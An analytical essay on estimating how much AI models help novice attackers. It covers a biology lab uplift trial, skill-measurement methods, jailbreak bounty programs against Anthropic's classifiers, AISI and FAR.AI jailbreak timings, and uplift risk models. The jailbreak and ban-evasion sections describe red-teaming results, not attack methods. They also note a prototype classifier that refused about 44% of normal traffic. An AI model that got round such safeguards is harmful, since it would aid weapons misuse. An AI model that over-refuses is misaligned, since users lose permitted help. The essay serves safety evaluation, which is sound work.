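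In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices work at a laboratory bench, which is different from answering questions on a computer. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to complete tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off.

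| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference, with rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points (−9 to +6) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 points (−2 to +29) |

The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the numbers of participants. The percentages for the whole workflow correspond to only four people with models and five without. Hong and colleagues reported a P value of 0.759 for this comparison, so a difference at least this large would be common if the models had no effect. For growing cells, the task with the most notable difference, the P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

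Hong and colleagues then combined the data from the individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with both a moderate disadvantage and a more than twofold benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, reports a positive but statistically insignificant trend across the steps of the work.

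*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports that the participants were undergraduates. Their experience matched that of the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues fairly well, but they had not yet finished the kind of degree that Anthropic uses as its example. Biology graduates with the same models might have completed the workflow more often, and OpenAI and Anthropic would both count those graduates as low-skill attackers. The models also dated from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

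The trial can't show which skill the participants were missing. Some may have asked the models poor questions, while others may have received good instructions but failed to carry them out by hand. In the computer-based study, the models' own scores helped separate these explanations, but Hong and colleagues had no such score because a language model can't do physical lab work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes another laboratory study, a pilot with participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The word "novice" is relative here, since the participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research center, and may have been experts in another science. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained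 people in biology.

None of these studies gave both novices and experts the same model. Testing whether expertise increases or reduces uplift would take four groups: novices with and without the model, and experts with and without it. Expertise could reduce uplift, as with the fluent translator who has little use for a translation program, or increase it, because an expert asks better questions and catches more errors. One commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, suggested adding a category of researchers with two to five years of postdoctoral work.

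### Credentials and years of experience

The easiest way to measure expertise is to look at a person's degrees, job titles and years of work. Anthropic does this when it gives a degree as an example, and RAND's levels and the expertise grades in Common Criteria also rely partly on professional background. People can estimate this background even for attackers they will never meet. But this measure misses people who taught themselves, and a degree in the right subject doesn't guarantee practical skill.

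AISI grades hacking tasks, rather than people, by the years of experience a human would need to complete them. The levels are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models completed apprentice tasks about 50% of the time in late 2025, up from about 10% in early 2024. In 2025, it also tested the first model to complete any expert task.

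These grades are easy to understand, but they assume that people with more years of experience can do harder tasks, which research on hiring gives reason to doubt. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between earlier work experience and performance in a new job. Squaring that correlation shows that experience accounts for less than half of 1% of the variance in performance.

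The correlation shows that years of experience are a poor way to rank people who are all qualified. It doesn't show that a beginner can do an expert's job. Employers had already chosen the people in these studies, so most of those who could not do the work at all were missing. Much of the participants' experience may also have been in different roles. AISI's grades may therefore separate apprentice tasks from expert ones quite well, even though ten years in the job does little to predict whether a particular person could complete an expert task.

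### Ratings by peers

Colleagues often know who is good at a job, including the parts that are hard to test, such as choosing a promising approach or knowing when to give up. A company that wants a strong red team could ask experienced testers whom they would hire.

But people can rate only those whose work they have seen, and they may confuse skill with confidence or fame. Ratings from different groups are also hard to compare. The best programmer in a small office and the best at a leading AI developer may both get top marks from their colleagues, even if one is far more skilled. This method also can't be used for attackers who work in secret, because nobody can ask their colleagues to rate them.

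### Performance on reference tasks

The most direct method is to give people a set of tasks and see which ones they complete. This measures what they can do rather than how they learned it. It can also test the three skills separately, for example with one set of tasks on fine-tuning, another on the domain and a third on getting correct answers from a given model.

The result of a skills test depends on the choice of tasks. Short exercises may miss the persistence and planning that a month-long project takes, and people who have practiced similar exercises will look more skilled than they are. Testers must also decide whether participants may use AI, since the study of computer-based biology tasks found that novices with models could outscore experts without them. Real attackers won't take the test, so a laboratory can measure only its own staff or volunteers and has to assume how attackers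 compare with them.

Clymer and colleagues state such an assumption openly. Their safety case requires the members of the red team to be more competent on average than individual novice attackers, so that the time the members need is a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need. Researchers could check part of this assumption by giving the same reference tasks to the red team and to a sample of people who fit the definition of a novice. They would still have to judge whether real attackers resemble that sample.

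### A common scale for skill and difficulty

Counting completed tasks is not enough if some people receive harder tasks than others. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, solves this by placing people and tasks on the same scale. Its simplest version gives each person a skill θ and each task a difficulty b:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))*

Someone whose skill equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose a fine-tuning task has a difficulty of 1. A novice with a skill of 0 has a 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, chance of success. An engineer with a skill of 2 has a 1/(1 + 1/e), or about 73%, chance. The engineer's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 7.4 times the novice's. That ratio is the same for every task because it depends only on the two-unit difference in skill.

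To estimate a person's skill, testers find the θ that best fits the results. Suppose someone attempts five tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and completes four. The best estimate is about 1.9, but its standard error is about 1.3, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.4. Both the novice and the engineer fall within it. With ten tasks at each difficulty and the same success rate, the standard error would drop to 0.4. A useful measurement therefore takes dozens of tasks, which is expensive if each one lasts days.

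The scale also helps compare results from different studies. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimated difference on the cell culture task equals an increase of about 0.6 in θ − b, which means that access to the models helped as much as 0.6 units of additional skill would have. This estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 1.2.

Another use is to make the thresholds more exact. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it isn't clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose novices' skill is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model lowers a task's difficulty to 3.7. Only about one novice in 10,000 (0.01%) then has at least an even chance of success. But if 10,000 novices each try once, about 370 will succeed, because many of the others still have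 a small chance. A threshold would therefore have to specify both a share of novices and a probability of success.

The formula assumes that one number describes a person's skill. If linguists find fine-tuning harder than grammar and engineers find the opposite, no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Testers would then need a separate θ for each of the three skills. They can easily check whether "expert" covers one ability or several by having both groups attempt the same tasks and looking for this kind of disagreement.

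The formula also leaves out time, although a task becomes easier with more of it. One way to include time is to let the difficulty fall as the hours rise. The frontier h(s) is then the number of hours at which the difficulty equals the person's skill, since half the people at that level succeed there. In the invented Kalamang example, the novice needs 400 hours and the engineer needs 60. If every doubling of the time lowered the difficulty by 0.5, their skills would be about 1.4 units apart, and a novice who stopped after 60 hours would have about a 20% chance of success. The 0.5 is a guess, and measuring it would require a record of how many hours people at each skill level actually worked.

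## How can an attacker's hours be counted?

Skilled labor hours count only active work, but reports on how long a project took often give elapsed time or machine time instead. Elapsed time is all the time from start to finish, including nights and waiting. Machine time is the sum of the time each processor spends running.

### One project, three figures

Suppose two engineers fine-tune a model to translate Kalamang. They start at 9 a.m. on Monday and spend eight hours preparing the data. At 5 p.m. they start a training run on four graphics processors and go home. The run takes 40 hours and ends at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. Both engineers then check the translations until noon.

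| Kind of hour | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active person-hours | 2 people × (8 + 3) hours | 22 |
| Elapsed time | Monday 9 a.m. to Wednesday noon | 51 |
| Machine time | 4 processors × 40 hours | 160 |

Someone could truthfully say that this project took 22, 51 or 160 hours, but a labor budget counts only the 22. The figures also change independently. If eight processors can finish the run in half the time, the elapsed time drops from 51 to 31 hours, while the other two figures stay the same.

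Published figures often give elapsed time, which readers have to convert to labor hours themselves. AISI, for example, spent two weeks of concentrated work improving a model's scaffold, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by almost 10 percentage points. Those two weeks could mean 80 skilled labor hours for one full-time worker or 400 for a team of five.

Counting hours also requires a convention for what counts as active work. An engineer who checks a training run for two minutes every hour does little work, but can't easily do anything else that takes concentration. Someone who thinks about the problem on the way home is working, but that time doesn't appear in any log.

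### Ten people for one hour

Ten people working for one hour use the same labor as one person working for ten, but they will often achieve less. Some steps have to be done in order. For example, nobody can check the translations before the model has produced any. The single worker also starts the tenth hour knowing what failed in the first nine, while each of the ten people has only just read the instructions. To learn from one another, they have to spend part of the hour talking.

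Ten people working for one hour each can sometimes do better than one person working for ten hours. If the task depends on one good idea, one of them may think of it within the hour, while a person working alone could spend all ten hours on an approach that never works. A count of labor should therefore include the number of people and the hours each one worked, as well as the total hours.

### Counting hours from usage logs

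Tests of safeguards have produced some of the most detailed counts. The testers look for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model to answer a whole class of requests it is meant to refuse. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month test of a prototype. The researchers invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

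Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none answered more than five with about the same detail as the unguarded model. However, the prototype was too cautious for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of normal traffic.

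Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as active throughout any interval in which they sent at least one query. The total depends heavily on the length of the interval. If someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:10 and 11:40, the estimate is 15 minutes with five-minute intervals, one hour with half-hour intervals and two hours with one-hour intervals.

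To choose the length, Sharma and colleagues asked participants how many hours they had worked and received 69 answers. They picked the length that brought the total from the logs closest to the survey total. They repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the answers to see how much the result varied. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary is near the low end of that range.

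People may exaggerate their hours, which Sharma and colleagues warn could make the whole estimate too high. Participants received $50 for answering and were clearly told that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. Scripts that send queries automatically could also inflate the count, but removing the fastest traffic changed the average by less than 150 hours.

### From hours to a success rate

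The simplest way to interpret such a total is to assume that success is equally likely in every hour of work. Let λ be the rate of success per hour. In a very short period of length d, the chance of success is about λd, whatever happened before. Multiplying together the chances of failing in every short period up to time t gives exp(−λt), so:

*P(success by t) = 1 − exp(−λt)*

The best estimate of λ is the number of successes divided by the total hours, including the hours of everyone who failed. For example, in a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in one week trying to get past a version of the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanies the study. One participant, which was actually a team of two, found a universal jailbreak for all eight questions. The estimated rate is therefore one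 success per 3,700 hours, but the 95% interval is wide because there was only one success. It runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000.

If nobody succeeds, the estimated success rate is zero, but success may still be possible, so an upper limit is more useful. At a rate of λ successes per hour, the chance of no successes in H hours is exp(−λH), which falls to 5% when λH is ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/H. With no successes in 3,000 hours, this limit is about one success per 1,000 hours.

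That limit still leaves a persistent attacker with a substantial chance of success. At one success per 1,000 hours, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 hours of work, and a 63% chance in 1,000 hours. Estimating risk from these figures also requires knowing how many attackers there are and how long they persist.

For the 2025 prototype, the average estimate of 4,720 hours gives a limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Uncertainty in the hours alone means this limit could range from one per 1,100 hours to one per 2,500 hours.

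The result also depends on what counts as a success. One report to Sharma and colleagues at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had exploited an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers to the model. They did not count it, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it would have been just as useful to a real attacker. Counting it raises the upper limit to about one success per 1,000 hours.

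### Why the rate changes

The public demonstration provides evidence against a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If participants had worked the same number of hours each day and succeeded at a constant rate, the probability of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Learning is a likely explanation, especially since participants had to pass the levels one after another. But Anthropic also announced cash prizes two days after the start, which may have attracted more skilled people or persuaded others to keep trying.

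The rate can also fall. People get tired, and those who have tried all their ideas may repeat old ones. A simple formula that allows for both directions is:

*P(success by t) = 1 − exp(−(t/τ)ᵏ)*

Here τ, in hours, sets the overall difficulty. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is less than 1, and rises with time if k is greater than 1, as it would with learning.

The meaning of a failed test depends heavily on k. Suppose 100 equally skilled people each try for 30 hours, 3,000 hours in total, and none of them succeeds. The 95% upper limit on (30/τ)ᵏ is then 3/100. For one attacker who works for 300 hours, ten times as long as each tester, the limit is 10ᵏ times as high. If the rate of success is constant (k = 1), the attacker's chance of success is at most 26%. If k is 2, it could be up to 95%. Many short attempts are therefore weak evidence about one long attempt if people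 learn as they go.

Differences in skill cause another error. Suppose only ten of the 100 testers know enough to have any chance. Only their 300 hours then count, and the upper limit on the success rate for people like them is one per 100 hours instead of one per 1,000. Using the total hours makes the system look ten times as resistant to experts as the test has shown it to be.

Assuming a constant success rate can lead to an overestimate of the average person's chance of success. If one person in ten succeeds at a rate of one per 50 hours and the others never do, the average rate is one per 500 hours. A constant rate of one per 500 hours would imply that 63% of people succeed within 500 hours, but no more than 10% ever will. A separate problem is that testers may not have the same skills as real attackers.

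### Anthropic's later systems

Anthropic has since tested four more versions of its classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Participants again tried to get the model to answer eight questions about dangerous weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

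| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last-generation system used the same basic design as the 2025 prototype but refused far fewer harmless requests. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Participants had found none for the prototype in thousands of hours, but the more usable version was not as resistant. The one universal jailbreak of the single-classifier system took 100 hours.

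For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of work. They used the method from the 2025 study but set the interval to five minutes. The two totals may not be comparable, because a shorter interval counts less of the time people spend thinking between queries. The participants also sent about 114 queries per hour, so scripts may have done some of the work, in which case the total partly measures machine time.

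Because testers spent fewer hours on the production system than on the prototype, the upper limit on its rate of universal jailbreaks is looser, at about one per 580 hours. The limit depends on both how well the system resisted attacks and how long people tried, so a looser limit doesn't mean the production system is weaker.

The number of vulnerabilities per query is a fairer comparison, and Cunningham and colleagues use it as their main measure. But the counts are small. Assuming a constant rate per query, a production system no better than the last generation would still have had at most one of the two systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The trend in the table is encouraging but isn't conclusive for any single pair of systems.

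The only high-risk vulnerability in the production system took its finder 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours on the test. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Averages over successful attackers have the same problem, because people who would have needed 200 hours often give up after 40 and are never counted.

The program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. More queries from the program's participants might still have found none, since the outside experts had different skills and tools.

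### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures the same kind of attack with its own experts. The 40-fold difference in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is between two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI recorded how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse. The red-teamer needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second.

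The two times measure somewhat different work. For the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. This took only ten minutes partly because someone else had done the work earlier, as with the ready-made tool in IPA's examples. The second system required a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar one.

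Because there is only one time for each system, chance could also have a large effect on the ratio. If both times came from a constant-rate process, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from almost no difference to more than 1,500-fold. The figure of 40 is therefore imprecise, but AISI's description of the attacks makes a real improvement much more believable than the two times alone do, since the public weakness evidently no longer worked well enough.

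The improvement was also uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. He reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

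In 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which also worked on tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. This result can't be added to the earlier comparison, because the two systems in that comparison were tested with requests about biology.

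Another 2026 project measures the effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. To convert that to hours, we would need to know the attacker's hourly wage and how much of the money goes to labor. At $100 an hour, for example, $14,000 would pay for 140 hours if none of it went to computing.

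### Eight hours of machine-learning work

To bring out a capability by fine-tuning a model, an attacker has to do ordinary machine-learning engineering as well as get past refusals. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, measures how much of that engineering people and AI agents can do in a fixed time. An agent is a model with scaffolding that lets it carry out many steps by itself. The tasks are realistic problems from AI research, such as making a training script run faster. Machine-learning professionals attempted them for eight hours, so the agents' scores can be compared with theirs.

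At first, most of the human experts did better than the AI models. Leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts over eight hours, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with a METR researcher. The models improved considerably when they made several separate attempts and submitted the best result, but they still did not match the top experts.

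Separate attempts by an agent fit the constant-rate formula better than a person's hours do. If each attempt starts from scratch, the agent learns nothing from the previous one and doesn't get tired. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and they cannot help with a task the agent always fails.

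METR used RE-Bench again in early 2025 on two open-weight models. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the model matched a 24th-percentile expert with eight hours per task. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports the 28th percentile for a newer model with 16 hours per task. Because both the model and the time changed, readers can't tell from the four-point difference how much the extra eight hours contributed.

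Newer models have passed the human reference scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for the model on a scale normalized to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, released about three months earlier. On one task, the model cut a fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94. Google DeepMind still placed the overall result below the level at which it would suspect a dangerous ability to speed up AI research. Agents that can do such work would change how many human hours an attacker needs.

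METR has also introduced a measure, the time horizon, that is easy to confuse with working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of 30 minutes, which is how long the tasks take a person. The model may have spent much more or less time on them.

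Neither a time horizon nor an RE-Bench score includes the labor of the people who prepare the agent. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 was very sensitive to its scaffolding. An attacker's labor budget would have to include the hours spent building and adjusting that scaffolding, even if the agent then worked for eight hours without help.

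## How do attacker hours become an estimate of risk?

A developer may know that its safeguards take an attacker 100 hours to get past and still not know whether that is enough. That depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how often they would succeed without the model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines these quantities in an "uplift model", which estimates how much expected damage an AI assistant adds per year. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as connecting tests of safeguards to decisions about releasing a model.

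### From a time-cost curve to annual damage

The model describes novices who each attempt to cause one kind of large-scale harm. It has six inputs:

- *p(t)*, the time-cost curve, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it.
- *f_T(t)* is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest.
- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage per successful attempt.
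- *Q* is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an assistant without safeguards.
- *E(r)* is the total time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The time-cost curve has three versions: p_none if nobody deploys the assistant, p_pre if the assistant has no safeguards, and p_post if it has them. The annual risk R in each case is:

*R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt*

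*R_pre = aD ∫ p_pre(t) f_T(t) dt*

*R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt*

Each integral averages the probability of success over all the lengths of time that attackers might invest. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is R_post − R_none. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for R_none, but its own definitions call for p_none.)

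Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f_T and p_none, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. E(r) comes from a red team that tries to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes and grades each answer against what the unguarded model would give. Account bans would interrupt this work, so a second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a member of the main team would have been banned.

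The last step derives p_post from p_pre:

*p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)*

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests per day takes r/Q days to make r requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days, the same attacker finishes them E(r) days later, with the same chance of success. For example, 90 requests at three per day take 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes 20 days, the chance of success on day 50 equals the chance on day 30 without safeguards.

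### An invented example

Suppose attempts last one, three or twelve months.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 8% | 20% |

Because there are only three lengths, the integrals become sums:

*Without the model: 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.16%*

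*With the unguarded model: 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.10%*

The uplift is 2.94 percentage points per attempt. With 100 attempts per year and $10 million in damage per success, the unguarded model adds $29.4 million in expected damage per year.

Now suppose the safeguards cost every attacker a fixed two months, however many requests follow. This could happen if the attacker must first find a universal jailbreak. One-month attempts end before the attacker gets any help, three-month attempts have one useful month left, and twelve-month attempts have ten. Let the unguarded success rate at ten months be 17%. The average is then:

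*0.6 × 0% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 17% = 2.00%*

This puts the uplift at 0.84 points, but it also implies that the model makes one-month attackers worse off, since they would have succeeded 0.1% of the time without it. They could simply ignore the model. If all attackers choose whichever option gives them the better chance, the average is:

*0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 17% = 2.06%*

The uplift is then 0.90 points, or $9 million per year.

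| Length of attempt | Uplift without safeguards | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 points | 0 |
| 3 months | 4 points | 0 |
| 12 months | 12 points | 9 points |

The same two months remove all the uplift for impatient attackers but only a quarter of it for patient ones. Patient attackers therefore account for all the remaining uplift, although they make only a tenth of the attempts. Even they succeed only 17% of the time, so a measure such as "the hours within which half of attackers succeed" would not reflect their successes.

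Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. The AISI expert who needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak would lose about one working day, which would hardly change any row of the table. A novice working alone might lose much more time.

### The average delay is not enough

E(r) is a random variable that can also grow with the number of requests, so safeguards with similar average delays can leave different amounts of risk. The table compares the fixed delay with two alternatives. It uses an assumed 14% success rate at eight months and linear interpolation for the other missing values.

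| Effect of the safeguards | Uplift per attempt |
|---|---|
| Everyone loses two months at the start | 0.90 points |
| Half of attackers lose nothing, half lose four months | 1.77 points |
| Every month of work takes 1.2 months | 2.24 points |

The second case also has an average delay of two months, but its uplift is about twice as high. It could arise if half the attackers find a jailbreak that someone has already published. In the third case, twelve-month attackers still lose two months, while one-month attackers lose only about five days and get most of the model's help. A developer therefore needs the whole set of red-team results, including how the time grows from the first request to the last.

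Clymer and colleagues also use the model to ask how quickly a developer must react. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue at the pace they would have without safeguards. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, so the hypothetical developer has enough time if it fixes the problem within the one month it allows itself. Risk rises this slowly because attempts take a long time, and a month would be too slow for harms that an attacker could cause within days. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, although a widely publicized one might attract more people.

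### Six assumptions

The uplift model assumes that:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The time an attempt requires is the only factor through which the assistant affects risk.
5. Safeguards don't change which requests attackers make or in what order.
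6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. A, D and f_T are the same in all three versions of the risk formula, but a capable assistant could persuade more people to try, keep them working longer or help them cause more damage. Suppose it increases the number of attempts in the example by half. For every original attempt there are now 1.5 attempts, each with a 2.06% chance of success, so the uplift is 1.5 × 2.06 − 1.16 = 1.93 points, more than twice the earlier figure. Raising the number of attempts by half in the uplift formula would give only 1.35 points, because the formula would subtract a baseline for the new attempts, which would not have happened without the assistant. An assistant could also reduce the number of attempts, since the fear of being reported to the police may deter people who have plenty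 of time.

The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the attempts are independent. With 100 attempts at 2.06% each, the expected number is 2.06, and if the attempts are independent there is a 12% chance that none succeeds. If instead every attempt depends on one jailbreak, which has a 10% chance of leaking and would let 20.6% of attempts succeed, the expected number is still 2.06. But there is now at least a 90% chance of no successes, and about 21 successes would be expected if the jailbreak leaks. A developer that looks only at expected damage would treat the two situations as equal. Sharing methods can also raise the expected number itself if real attackers do it but the red team's members worked separately.

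The fifth assumption can make safeguards look more effective than they are. If each request takes much longer, attackers will probably drop the least useful requests and lose less time than E(r) implies. In the extreme case, as in the example, they ignore the model altogether.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false but say that all of them "can be made conservative", meaning that the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. For instance, it can use an upper limit for the number of useful requests per day. This works only if the developer knows which choices overstate the risk. A developer might assume that attackers are very capable in order to be cautious, but this lowers the estimated uplift if it raises p_none more than p_post.

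Cautious assumptions also multiply one another's effect on the estimate. If a developer doubles the number of attempts, the damage per success and the uplift per attempt to be safe, the estimate in the example rises eightfold, from $9 million to $72 million. With a threshold of $50 million, the developer would hold back the model even though the best estimate was less than a fifth of the limit. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it generally more helpful than no model.

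### How long do real attackers persist?

The example depends heavily on the invented shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects some evidence that could replace them, including a study of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable information about timing. A quarter of those plans took up to 20 days, a quarter took 21 to 95 days, a quarter took 96 to 285 days, and the rest took longer.

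About half of these attackers planned for more than three months, compared with a tenth in the invented example. As a rough match, suppose a quarter of attempts last one month, a quarter three months and half twelve months. The unguarded model's uplift is then 7.2 points, and the two-month delay reduces it to 4.5, so the safeguards remove 38% of the uplift instead of the 69% in the example. Twelve months is somewhat too long for the last group, since many of those plans took less than a year.

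For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the time intruders spent in a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% of intrusions lasted more than six months. This figure excludes preparation, and it depends on how quickly defenders notice an intruder as well as on the intruder's patience. Zhang treats both the intrusion data and the terrorism data as rough proxies, and both give elapsed time rather than hours of work. The terrorism data probably also omit people who gave up early, which would make attackers look more persistent than they are.

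### Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Some risk models let AI change more than the attacker's speed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by a RAND level 1 amateur to espionage by a level 5 state operation. It calculates the risk from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. AI can change all four factors. The paper assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which is equivalent to setting E(r) to zero in the uplift model.

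Labor affects the risk estimate through the number of attempts. For a ten-person group that attacks small companies with ransomware, the estimates were 1, 5 and 10 person-days per attack, with a mean of 4.25. That gives about 150 attempts per year, or roughly 640 person-days of work. If AI halved the labor per attack, the same group could in principle make 300 attempts per year, but some estimators expected other limits to matter, such as infrastructure and the risk of detection. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios.

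With the AI capabilities of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for level 1 phishing. There was no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Estimated risk fell for level 5 espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the baseline estimates and left out some of the very high values, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

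*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' safety thresholds using a similar formula, which multiplies attempts by success probability and harm, then adds up the results over different kinds of attack. The formula represents access to the AI model with a single multiplier, which is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. This is simpler than estimating E(r), but one multiplier can't describe how safeguards affect attackers with different amounts of patience. In the invented example, the right multiplier for the same two-month delay would be 0.31 with the original attackers and 0.62 with the more patient ones. Anterola and colleagues chose all the values in their cyber model themselves, for illustration, and want them replaced with expert estimates and incident data.

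### Asking experts for the missing numbers

For their ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates. One scenario required 50 estimates per expert, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model play five different specialists.

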